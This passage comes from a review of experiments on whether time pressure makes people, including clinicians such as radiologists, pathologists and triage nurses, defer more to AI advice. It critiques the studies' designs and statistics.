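In the other experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the same 159 people worked with and without time pressure, with the clocks on in alternate five-minute shifts. Overreliance on advice shown first was 56% with the clocks and 51% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On its own, this result would look like a failure to replicate the larger experiment.

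The order of the shifts suggests another explanation. People who started without the clocks worked more slowly in that first shift than in any later one. After one shift under time pressure, they stayed fast even when the clocks were removed. Swaroop and colleagues think that people learned a quick way of doing the task and kept using it, even though it made them somewhat less accurate. Comparing each person's timed and untimed shifts therefore understated the effect of the clocks, because that effect carried over into untimed shifts that followed timed ones.

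Observing nurses after the queue clears may not show whether time pressure caused their deference to the AI risk score. Nurses who keep following the score could be acting on a habit they formed during the rush. Comparing them with nurses who have only used the software in quiet periods would help distinguish such a habit from deference that never depended on time pressure.

### Whether some people always overrely

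In early trials of the alien task, many participants reported either ignoring the AI or relying on it heavily, so Swaroop and colleagues asked whether overreliance is a stable trait. They split participants into a more overreliant half and a less overreliant half. In the larger experiment, a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with and without the clocks.

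Participants spent only twenty minutes on one kind of puzzle, which is a short test of a trait. The prediction also pooled people who saw advice in different arrangements, so some of the consistency may come from the display rather than the person. In the experiment with alternating shifts, behaviour in the first shift predicted behaviour in the other three only if the first shift was timed. The untimed comparison included only 41 people, but it raises the possibility that a calm training session would not reveal who defers when rushed.

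Personality questionnaires did not identify the overreliers either. Swaroop and colleagues measured the five broad traits psychologists commonly use, such as neuroticism and agreeableness, and enjoyment of effortful thinking. No correlation with overreliance was statistically significant, although the questionnaires were short and therefore imprecise. The researchers also report that overreliers answered faster, but the correlations they give, −0.04 and −0.02, are far too small to be significant in groups of this size, so those figures may be mislabelled.

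Only the less overreliant half scored higher than both the AI alone and the people without advice. This is partly true by definition, since people who reject bad advice tend to score better. But the pattern was nearly the same when Swaroop and colleagues sorted people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

Answering before seeing the advice also helped the overreliers on hard puzzles. Under time pressure, their accuracy on these was 70% when they answered first and 55% when the advice came first. The other half did about equally well either way, but answering first took them longer. The analysis was exploratory and used only the people in the random mix, so a separate study would need to test whether hospitals should slow down only certain nurses on certain cases.

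### Time to look and time to reconsider

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately limited the time people had to look at a problem and the time they had to decide what to do about the AI's advice. In a spatial reasoning task and a count estimation task, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

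Cao and colleagues found that the effect of having less time to look depended on the task. Time to reconsider had a clearer effect. People tended to keep their first answers, but they followed the AI more when they had longer to weigh its suggestion. Time pressure at this stage therefore reduced deference, the opposite of what Rice's results would suggest.

Both this result and the alien experiment fit the anchoring account, in which hurried people stay close to whatever came first. The saved-effort account can also explain some of this, because keeping an answer one has already given takes no work. A triage nurse who has settled on level 2 and then sees the AI's score of 3 with only seconds left may well keep the 2. If the nurse sees the 3 at the start, they may never get to 2.

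In a face-matching experiment, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, limited only how long participants could look at the photographs. They showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the photographs disappeared, participants said whether both showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer, with no time limit. The system was right for 92.3% of pairs, and participants were told this in the instructions.

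People who had looked for 2 seconds were right about 63% of the time on their own and 78% with the system's help. After 10 seconds, the figures were 68% and 80%. The system therefore improved accuracy more after the shorter look, and it narrowed the gap between the time limits from about 5 percentage points to about 2. Participants also changed their answers more often after the shorter look (17.7% of pairs, compared with 14.8%).

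The rise in switching under time pressure is weaker evidence of greater deference than it seems. Hua and colleagues point out that people who make more mistakes disagree more often with an accurate system, so they have more chances to switch. On a rough calculation from the study's averages, people disagreed with the system about 36% of the time after 2 seconds and 32% after 10. They switched in about half of these disagreements after 2 seconds and slightly less than half after 10. Much of the extra switching therefore came from extra disagreement, and only part of it from greater willingness to defer to the system.

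Participants would have done far better at every time limit by always following the system, which was right for 92% of pairs while they were right for about 65%. But they kept their own answer in roughly half of the disagreements. They switched most often when they were unsure. When the system was right, people who had called their first answer a guess switched in 30% of cases, compared with 7% for people who had called it definite. This fits Lee and Moray's idea that people weigh trust in the machine against confidence in themselves.

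It is unclear whether the time pressure made people accept more of the system's errors. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced the number of right answers by 44% after the 2-second look and by 31% after the 10-second look. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each time limit. An earlier version of the experiment, with faces that were easier to match, showed no significant effects despite a large sample. Hua and colleagues suspect that its participants did too well on their own for the system to make much difference.

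### Pressure from a queue

In triage, time pressure usually comes from the people waiting rather than from a clock on the screen. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, simulated this with a service counter where customers wanted a joke. Participants saw a customer's ratings of four jokes, then recommended one of eight others. An algorithm made its own choice using the same ratings and a database of other people's tastes. Participants saw that choice only if they clicked a button.

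The instructions from Snyder and colleagues describe five five-minute rounds. In the busy condition, a new customer arrived every 8 seconds on average. A participant who spent 10 seconds on each customer would have seven or eight waiting by the end of a round. Participants earned more when customers liked the jokes and when they served customers quickly, and the time bonus counted both waiting and service time. Roughly 400 people took part, according to *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, a University of Michigan news article about the research.

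Busier queues and a better algorithm both made participants more willing to use the algorithm's advice. With the better algorithm, they recommended better jokes than people who had no algorithm, and with the worse one they recommended slightly poorer jokes. Participants would have gained from working faster in every condition, but the algorithm reduced service times only when the queue was busy and the algorithm was good. Snyder and colleagues found that in the other conditions, the time people spent deciding whether to use the advice could cancel out the time it might have saved.

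A busy queue also gives people more chances to try the algorithm's advice and see how it turns out, which makes the queue's effect harder to interpret. In an earlier version of the work, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), participants relied on the algorithm very little overall, and the effect of the queue grew as the experiment went on. Participants with busy queues may therefore have relied on the algorithm more partly because they had learned it was good, and not only to save time. They saw what they had earned from each customer immediately after serving that customer. Triage nurses often lack such prompt feedback, so they may not learn this from a busy shift.

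### Why the results disagree

The findings disagree partly because Rice's group emphasised how much people depended on the aid, while Rieger and Manzey emphasised how well people and the aid performed. A shortage of time can both increase dependence and lower accuracy, because it also makes people's own judgement worse.

A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose a person follows the aid without looking in some share of cases, chosen at random, and relies on their own judgement in the rest. Their overall accuracy is then:

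accuracy = share deferred × aid's accuracy + (1 − share deferred) × own accuracy

In this hypothetical example, a person with plenty of time defers in 20% of cases, and time pressure lowers their own accuracy by 10 percentage points. The table compares the results if they still defer in 20% of cases under time pressure with the results if they defer in 60%.

| Aid and task | Unhurried, defers in 20% | Hurried, defers in 20% | Hurried, defers in 60% |
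|---|---|---|---|
| Aid 95% accurate, easy task (own accuracy 90%, hurried 80%) | 91% | 83% | 89% |
| Aid 95% accurate, hard task (own accuracy 70%, hurried 60%) | 75% | 67% | 81% |
| Aid 70% accurate, easy task (own accuracy 90%, hurried 80%) | 86% | 78% | 74% |

In the first row, greater deference makes up for most of the performance lost to time pressure, but the person still does slightly worse than with plenty of time. A researcher who compared only the first and last columns would report that time pressure did not help. In the second row, the same increase in deference makes the hurried person do better than the unhurried one, as Tunstall and Rice found for targets that were hard to find. In the third row, the extra deference makes performance even worse, as it did in the drone task when the aid was unreliable.

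An aid's place in this table depends on who uses it. The 2021 luggage aid was right 85% of the time. That accuracy would have made it very useful in the face-matching task, but it was slightly harmful for people who could already judge 88% of bags correctly. The same software could therefore help a newly qualified nurse in a rush and make an experienced one less accurate.

Cao's participants followed the AI less when they had less time to reconsider. The order of advice and the point at which time ran short can together explain this, but differences in accuracy can't. Deadlines increased deference most clearly when people saw the advice before answering, as in the alien task. When people answered first, a shorter look at the faces increased switching, but less time to reconsider reduced it. Order doesn't explain every result, because advice also came first in the 2021 luggage experiment and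 dependence did not rise.

The experiments also differ in how strong the time pressure was and in whether each person worked under both time limits. A 5-second limit that still allows a reasonable search of a bag is a weaker test than one that makes a search impossible. Rieger and Manzey's 2020 experiments tested the same people under both limits, as did the alien experiment in which the habit of working fast persisted. A similar carry-over could have hidden some effect of time pressure in the luggage task, although the 2021 experiment, which gave each person only one limit, also found no increase in dependence.

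*Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools, assumes that time pressure increases reliance and calls the evidence for this "robust". In its validation study, programmers had either one hour or four to build a web application, and the paper counts a higher average score in the one-hour group as a sign that the measure works. The assumption is reasonable when people can use the tool from the start, as these programmers could. The same test would be a poor way to validate a measure of deference among nurses who choose a triage level before the software shows its own, because nurses with only seconds to reconsider might defer less.

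## Clinicians given wrong advice without a deadline

Most people in these laboratory experiments were new to the task, so they had little expertise to help them recognize a wrong answer. Several experiments with clinicians have tested whether years of training protect them from following wrong advice when they have time to think. The results give a baseline for judging how much more clinicians defer under time pressure.

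### Physicians with a flawed language model

In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. They describe the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, alongside ordinary reference sources. Twenty-two physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

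*Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, describes the scoring. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know each physician's group gave points for each part. Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given advice containing errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the top diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%.

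The second group's 73.3% understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because it includes three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the second group averaged about 62% on the others, some 23 points below the first. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors. If the wrong advice affected only those who consulted it, their scores on the cases with wrong advice fell by roughly 33 points.

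The physicians had a limit of 75 minutes, or 12.5 minutes per case, which is loose compared with the three to five minutes a triage nurse has. The nurse also has less choice about whether to see the advice, since triage software shows its suggestion to everyone.

Every participant in the trial had taken the course, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. The trial therefore shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent deference, but not whether the training reduced it. (The trial team later tested a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.) The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

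Other trials don't settle that second question, because their results differ on how much sound advice helps. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians with AI training scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 American physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. The flawed set may still have left Qazi's physicians better off than no advice if they gained as much from sound advice as those in the first of these trials, but it probably left them worse off if they gained as little as Goh's.

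### Wrong categories and missed cancers on mammograms

The best-known earlier experiment produced a much larger effect. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI system but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

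Sánchez gives the results by experience. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the moderately experienced, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for the most experienced, 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience therefore made almost no difference when the suggestion was right but a large one when it was wrong. A hospital that assessed its staff only on cases the software got right would see little reason to prefer its most experienced people for the job.

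These falls combine the harm done by wrong advice with the help given by correct advice, because they compare readings with a wrong suggestion to readings with a correct one. An unaided radiologist might have scored somewhere in between.

In a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This drop reflects omission errors and suggests that a missing prompt can mislead professionals, as a wrong prompt does. The size of the drop is uncertain, though, because the study had only ten readers and its test set contained an unusually high share of AI errors.

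Deference of this kind may not be specific to machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent under both labels. Some of what researchers count as automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice when uncertain, and a nurse might follow a senior colleague's mistaken score of 3 as readily as the software's.

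### Biased models and explanations

Software designers often propose explanations, believing that a clinician who sees the reasons for a recommendation can tell when it is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They deliberately biased some of the models, including one that overestimated the chance of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older.

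Clinicians diagnosed about 73% of conditions correctly without AI. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% with a biased model, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the biased model also explained its predictions, their accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

In an editorial published with the trial, Rohan Khera of Yale University and his co-authors predicted that clinicians' usual time pressures would make such errors worse. This is a plausible guess that the trial did not test, because it did not vary the time allowed. The laboratory experiments give the prediction some support when people see the advice first, and less when they answer before seeing it.

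*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice increased their chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably this refers to the odds), while wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below its level without AI. The people who gain most from correct advice may therefore also lose most from wrong advice, and a hospital can't judge whether a model helps overall without knowing how often each occurs.

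### Advice that clinicians reject

Clinicians do not accept all AI advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, observed 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. For each patient, the physician prescribed doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen by the bed then showed an AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and the physician could change the prescription. The researchers had made up the AI's recommendations, which were safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for two.

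Physicians rejected the unsafe recommendations significantly more often than the safe ones. The difference was clearest in the vasopressor dose, where final prescriptions differed from the AI's recommendation by an average of 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute when it was safe and 0.30 when it was unsafe. Before seeing any advice, physicians typically differed from the group's average dose by 0.04, so a gap of 0.30 is much larger than ordinary disagreement between doctors.

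The results for fluid are harder to interpret. Final doses were 171 millilitres an hour away from the safe recommendations and 155 away from the unsafe ones. The usual spread between physicians was larger than either, at 217. These distances also depend on how extreme the recommendation was, because a physician can move towards a wildly wrong dose and still end up far from it.

The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. They looked at each explanation about 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. There was also no relation between how useful the physicians said an explanation was and how much they looked at it. Nagendran and colleagues conclude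 that explanations did not protect people from bad advice. But their test was weak, because each patient's explanations were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or not, so reading them closely would have revealed little.

Nagendran and colleagues deliberately chose extreme doses, which are easier to reject, to find a lower limit on how often physicians follow dangerous advice. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, so most physicians could recognise the danger. Physicians would probably accept subtler errors more often. In triage, suggesting level 5 for a patient who is struggling to breathe would be a similarly extreme error. Suggesting level 3 for the man with chest pain would be a subtler one, because many patients with chest pain do turn out to be level 3.

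The physicians also committed to a dose before they saw the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes recent research in which physicians deferred more when the AI's recommendation came before their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. The order of advice therefore matters for experienced clinicians as well as for volunteers treating imaginary aliens, even without a deadline.

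Speed is evidently not the only thing that affects whether people reject bad advice. The intensive-care physicians took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient, less than half the time Qazi's physicians had, and still refused most of the dangerous vasopressor advice. They had their own view of the right dose, and the error was large enough to conflict with it.

### Estimates from the reviews

Two systematic reviews have tried to quantify deference across studies. For her doctoral thesis at City University London, Kate Goddard screened 13,821 search results from medicine, aviation and other fields and kept 74 studies. She pooled four healthcare studies that compared people who received wrong computer advice with people who judged the same kind of case without it. Three were about electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and one was about nurses checking orders for children's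 drug infusions.

Participants in the four studies made 231 of 427 decisions (54%) incorrectly with wrong advice, compared with 172 of 407 (42%) without it. Goddard calculated that wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11 to 44%).

The error rate was 42% without advice and 54% with wrong advice. These figures suggest that nearly four in five of the errors made with wrong advice would have happened anyway. Attributing the whole 54% to automation bias would overstate the effect of the advice by a factor of more than four. The high error rate without advice also suggests that these were difficult cases. Software and people often make errors on the same difficult cases, so errors from real software may do less additional harm than errors an experimenter plants in cases that clinicians would otherwise get right.

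Goddard regards negative consultations, in which people change a right answer to a wrong one after receiving advice, as the clearest measure of automation bias. In four studies with similar designs, they occurred in 6 to 11% of cases. However, most studies that report this measure do so only in passing and have no control group, and some people change a right answer on second thoughts even without advice. The 6 to 11% is also a share of all cases, including those in which such a change was impossible.

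The figures from these studies are not interchangeable, because some compare wrong advice with right advice and others compare it with none.

| Study and measure | Comparison | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues: reasoning score | 84.9% with sound advice | 73.3% (half the advice wrong) |
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct category, least experienced | 79.7% with right advice | 19.8% |
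| Dratsch and colleagues: correct category, most experienced | 82.3% with right advice | 45.5% |
| Taib and colleagues: cancers detected | 71% without AI | 39% |
| Jabbour and colleagues: correct diagnoses | 73% without AI | 61.7% |
| Goddard, four pooled studies: correct decisions | 58% without advice | 46% |

Only the last three rows show how far clinicians' performance falls below their unaided level when the advice is wrong. The drop is 11 or 12 percentage points in the two larger bodies of evidence and 32 in the study of ten readers. A fair baseline for clinicians without a deadline is therefore a loss of at least 10 points from wrong advice, and possibly much more when the error is a missing warning.

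Goddard also found studies with no automation bias. In one, the computer's false alarms on medical images looked different from the mistakes people usually make, and readers dismissed them easily. This agrees with the intensive-care results. Clinicians catch an error they would never make alone more easily than one that matches a tempting first impression.

The other review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), examined when the bias appears. Earlier researchers had linked it to multitasking, but Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically in diagnosis, where checking the machine's answer takes a lot of work. Confirming a suggested diagnosis can require nearly as much reasoning as reaching one unaided. They concluded that the mental load of the decision matters, and that reducing it might reduce the bias. Few of the studies had tested the bias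 statistically against a control condition, so this explanation rests on comparisons between quite different experiments.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in simulated cases, with software that sometimes gave a false alert or failed to warn of a danger. When the software was wrong, students made more errors of both commission (following false alerts) and omission (missing dangers it had not flagged), but neither interruptions nor more complex cases made these errors more common. In a related analysis, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured how long participants viewed the information needed to check a prescription. Participants checked less when they had the software, and when it was wrong, those who checked less made more errors. If interruptions do not increase deference but less checking does, a deadline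 should increase deference mainly when it is short enough to prevent checking.

### What planted errors can and cannot measure

To observe enough errors in a short session, researchers must make the advice wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. It was wrong in half of the cases for Qazi's second group, a third for the intensive-care physicians and 30% for Dratsch's radiologists. The software in the earlier worked example was wrong for 10.5% of patients.

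The frequency of wrong suggestions affects the total harm more than the harm per error. If the least experienced radiologists read 1,000 mammograms and were as susceptible as they were in Dratsch's experiment, 300 wrong suggestions would lead to about 180 more misreadings than correct suggestions would, and 50 wrong suggestions would lead to about 30 more. An experiment with frequent errors can therefore show that radiologists are susceptible, but not how many patients are at risk.

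How readily clinicians follow wrong advice may also depend on how often the advice is wrong. A radiologist who notices several absurd suggestions in one session has reason to distrust the next. Goddard cites studies in which people monitored a highly reliable system less closely than a mediocre one. Studies that plant errors may therefore overestimate how often advice misleads clinicians in practice, but underestimate how likely clinicians are to follow a wrong suggestion when errors are rare.

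The objection is also weaker for flags than for software in general. About 70% of the flags in the worked example were false. A nurse responding to such flags gets wrong advice more often than any of these clinicians did, though most of it leads to needless upgrades rather than missed illness.

Some experimenters also build trust before they introduce errors. Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, and the first recommendation to every intensive-care physician was safe. This could inflate deference, but clinicians come to trust good software in the same way over months of use. The order may also not matter much. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis*, a review of AI for Alzheimer's disease, describes an experiment in which the order of right and wrong suggestions did not change how readily physicians accepted later ones.

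Experiments may overstate deference among clinicians who defer to save effort, because mistakes on written cases harm no one. Evidence from electrocardiograms suggests that clinicians still defer when mistakes can harm patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of automated readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They rejected wrong advice far more often than Dratsch's radiologists did, but in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for their heart rhythm or to prevent clots.

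*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a recent trial in ordinary practice, found no sign of deference. It compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the groups. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is only weak evidence about how physicians respond to wrong advice, because the researchers did not plant errors and a physician who accepts a correct assessment may write the same note as one who reached it alone.

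Clinicians at work can also ask another question or look at the patient again, a protection that written cases leave out. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis used fixed text or structured tasks. A triage nurse can check signs such as skin colour or laboured breathing in seconds. Experiments with written cases may therefore overstate deference when the deciding evidence is easy to see, and estimate it more accurately when the evidence is a subtle pattern in the history.

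A deadline can also add fewer errors when clinicians already make many without one. Dratsch's least experienced radiologists were right about only one in five mammograms when the suggestion was wrong, so time pressure could not have lowered their accuracy much further. The most experienced were still right nearly half the time, so their accuracy could have fallen more. An experiment that added a deadline and tested only beginners might find no effect because they would already be following most of the wrong advice without it.

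## Clinicians given AI advice against the clock

Very few experiments have combined trained clinicians, AI advice and a time limit. Only one covered here compared the same clinicians with and without a limit. It tested pathologists, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, so their performance had room to fall under a deadline.

### Ten seconds to judge a tumour

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a tumour works only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test can miss a mutation and lead doctors to the wrong treatment. Pathologists usually estimate by eye because counting takes too long, and their estimates vary widely.

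Each expert first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI model that showed its own percentage and examples of the cells it had counted. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest, none of which the researchers had planted. In each session, ten of the images had a 10-second countdown.

Experts could still submit an answer after the ten-second limit, although the image blurred when three-quarters of the time had gone. The limit was the average time of the fastest person in a pilot, according to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a companion analysis of the same experiment.

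| Measure | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The experts were more accurate with the AI, although some of the gain may come from practice, since the AI session was always second. The countdown seems to have hurt their performance less when they had the AI, but a direct test found no significant difference between its effects with and without the AI (p = 0.46).

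One common DNA test requires 25% tumour content, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 judgments made with AI, an expert switched to the AI's side of 25%. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. These 38 negative consultations are 7% of those 560 judgments, within the 6 to 11% that Goddard found in earlier studies.

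The AI reduced the average error, but more of these switches across the threshold went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In triage, too, a nurse's risk estimates might become more accurate on average while more patients end up on the wrong side of a threshold.

### What 38 reversals can show

Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown, but this is only weak evidence that time pressure has no effect on them. With 19 cases in each half, the data are compatible with a true rise or fall of about four percentage points, more than half the rate itself. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect a change.

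They conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because the average error in these cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points, but they did not test this difference statistically. The errors varied widely from case to case, so the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6 by a rough calculation and could easily be due to chance.

Some of the 38 reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 22% one day might well estimate 28% two weeks later, and if the AI's estimate is also above 25%, the change looks like a negative consultation. A repeat session without AI would have shown how often experts reverse themselves anyway. Counting how often right answers became wrong when the AI was also right could give a partial answer from the existing data.

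The rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 is statistically firmer (p = 0.017), but inconsistency affects it as well. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The formula uses absolute differences, so any change of mind counts as reliance, even a change away from the AI. Suppose an expert first says 30%, the AI says 50%, and the expert ignores the AI but drifts by 5 points anyway. The measured reliance is 0.17 if the drift is away from the AI's figure and 0.25 if it is toward it. If time pressure doubles the drift to 10 points, these values become 0.25 and 0.50. Time pressure could therefore raise this measure just by making people less consistent.

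A regression that predicts the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's gives a similar result. The weight on the AI was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. But the AI's estimate also gets some weight in this regression when an expert simply judges the image again, because the new estimate and the AI's both tend towards the true percentage.

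Even if the whole increase is real, it does not prove bias, because it may have been the right response to the countdown. The best way to combine two independent, unbiased estimates is to weight each in inverse proportion to its squared error. The experts' own average error was 13% larger under time pressure, so its square was 27% larger. If 0.48 was the right weight to give the AI without the countdown, the right weight with it would be 0.54, which is exactly the rise that Rosbach and colleagues observed. The close match is partly luck, since the experts' and the AI's errors were probably not independent and 0.48 may have been the wrong starting point.

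### Experience and confidence

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues grouped them into four bands by years of experience, from under 5 to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each band. The gap between the least and most experienced bands would be 0.18, though only two people were in the least experienced band. Experts had also rated their confidence on a five-point scale when working alone, and reliance was 0.03 lower for each additional point.

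Confidence in the answers given with AI had the opposite relationship with reliance, which was 0.08 higher for each additional point of confidence. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured makes people follow the AI. But the experts rated their confidence after answering, so it is just as plausible that they felt sure because their answers ended up close to the AI's.

The analysis of experience didn't include the countdown, so it can't test the prediction from Klein's work that time pressure increases deference less among experts. The data are weak evidence against Lee and Moray's idea that hurried people defer because they lose confidence in themselves. Reliance rose under the countdown, but average confidence with the AI was almost the same with the countdown (3.63) as without it (3.65). The evidence is weak because seeing the AI's answer may have reassured people who would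 otherwise have felt unsure.

### When the AI repeats the expert's mistake

A count of negative consultations leaves out people who were wrong from the start. Some of them see a wrong AI output that matches their own mistake, which researchers call false confirmation. Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rikard Rosenbacke in which physicians judged the risk of repeated ear infections. Hardly any of the physicians revised a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of the study's errors.

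To look for the same pattern among the pathologists, the companion analysis took cases in which both the first and the final estimate were more than 5 points off. It then compared two groups:

- In 78 cases, the AI was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. The AI's weight in the final estimate was 0.60 and the expert's own was 0.25.
- In 139 cases, the AI was more than 15 points away. The weights were 0.43 for the AI and 0.47 for the expert.

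Experts were also more confident in the first group, averaging 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that experts give more weight to wrong AI advice when it matches their own judgment.

The result for confidence is plausible, but the evidence for a difference in weights is weak. When two numbers are close together, it is hard to tell which one a third number follows, and the weight of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17. Chance alone would often produce a gap about as large as the one between 0.60 and 0.43. The selection of cases may also have widened the gap, because the first group included only final estimates that were wrong in the same direction as the AI.

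Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen false confirmation, but report that it weakened it. They base this on how the AI's distance from the expert's final estimate varied with its distance from the first one. Without the countdown, each extra 10 points of initial disagreement left the final estimate another 6.5 points from the AI. With the countdown, the figure was 5.6. But an expert who gives the AI a fixed weight of 0.35 will always leave 65% of the gap, however far the AI is from their first estimate. Raising that weight to 0.44 in every case would produce the change from 6.5 to 5.6. The result therefore seems to reflect the rise in reliance on the AI, measured another way, and is weak evidence about false confirmation.

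False confirmation could easily happen in triage, since nurses and software rely on so much of the same evidence. If the nurse with the chest-pain patient had been leaning towards level 3 instead of 2, a software suggestion of 3 might have convinced the nurse within seconds.

### Two minutes for an injured child

Estimating tumour content is very different from triage, since no patient is getting worse and nobody is waiting. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to triage, using an online experiment on emergency care for injured children. They recruited 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers from six American health systems. Each provider worked through 12 cases based on real patients and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. The researchers chose cases that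 a statistical model had rated as borderline for one of the two treatments.

A recorded voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the findings of the examination, which took 91 seconds on average. Providers could answer until 30 seconds after the recording ended. In three cases they had no AI. In another three, a screen collected the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the same screen also showed a risk level and a recommendation for each treatment once the recording had ended. The researchers made a quarter of these recommendations wrong.

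Providers made the right decision about 56% of the time without AI and roughly 65% of the time when it gave them both information and recommendations. After adjustment, the odds of a right decision were 1.80 times as high with both as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone had no clear effect, with an odds ratio of 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98). Neither kind of support slowed providers down.

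The difference between the two kinds of support was also not statistically significant, so the gain cannot be confidently credited to the recommendations. Part of the gain appeared before any recommendation was shown, when the screens were still identical. Among answers that providers settled on before the voice had finished, 64% were right in the cases that went on to show a recommendation, compared with 55% in the cases with information alone. Some of this gap arises because providers who later corrected a wrong answer were not counted in the early group, but chance differences between the groups of cases may also explain some of it.

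What providers did after seeing a recommendation is more revealing. The table covers those who had already chosen an answer.

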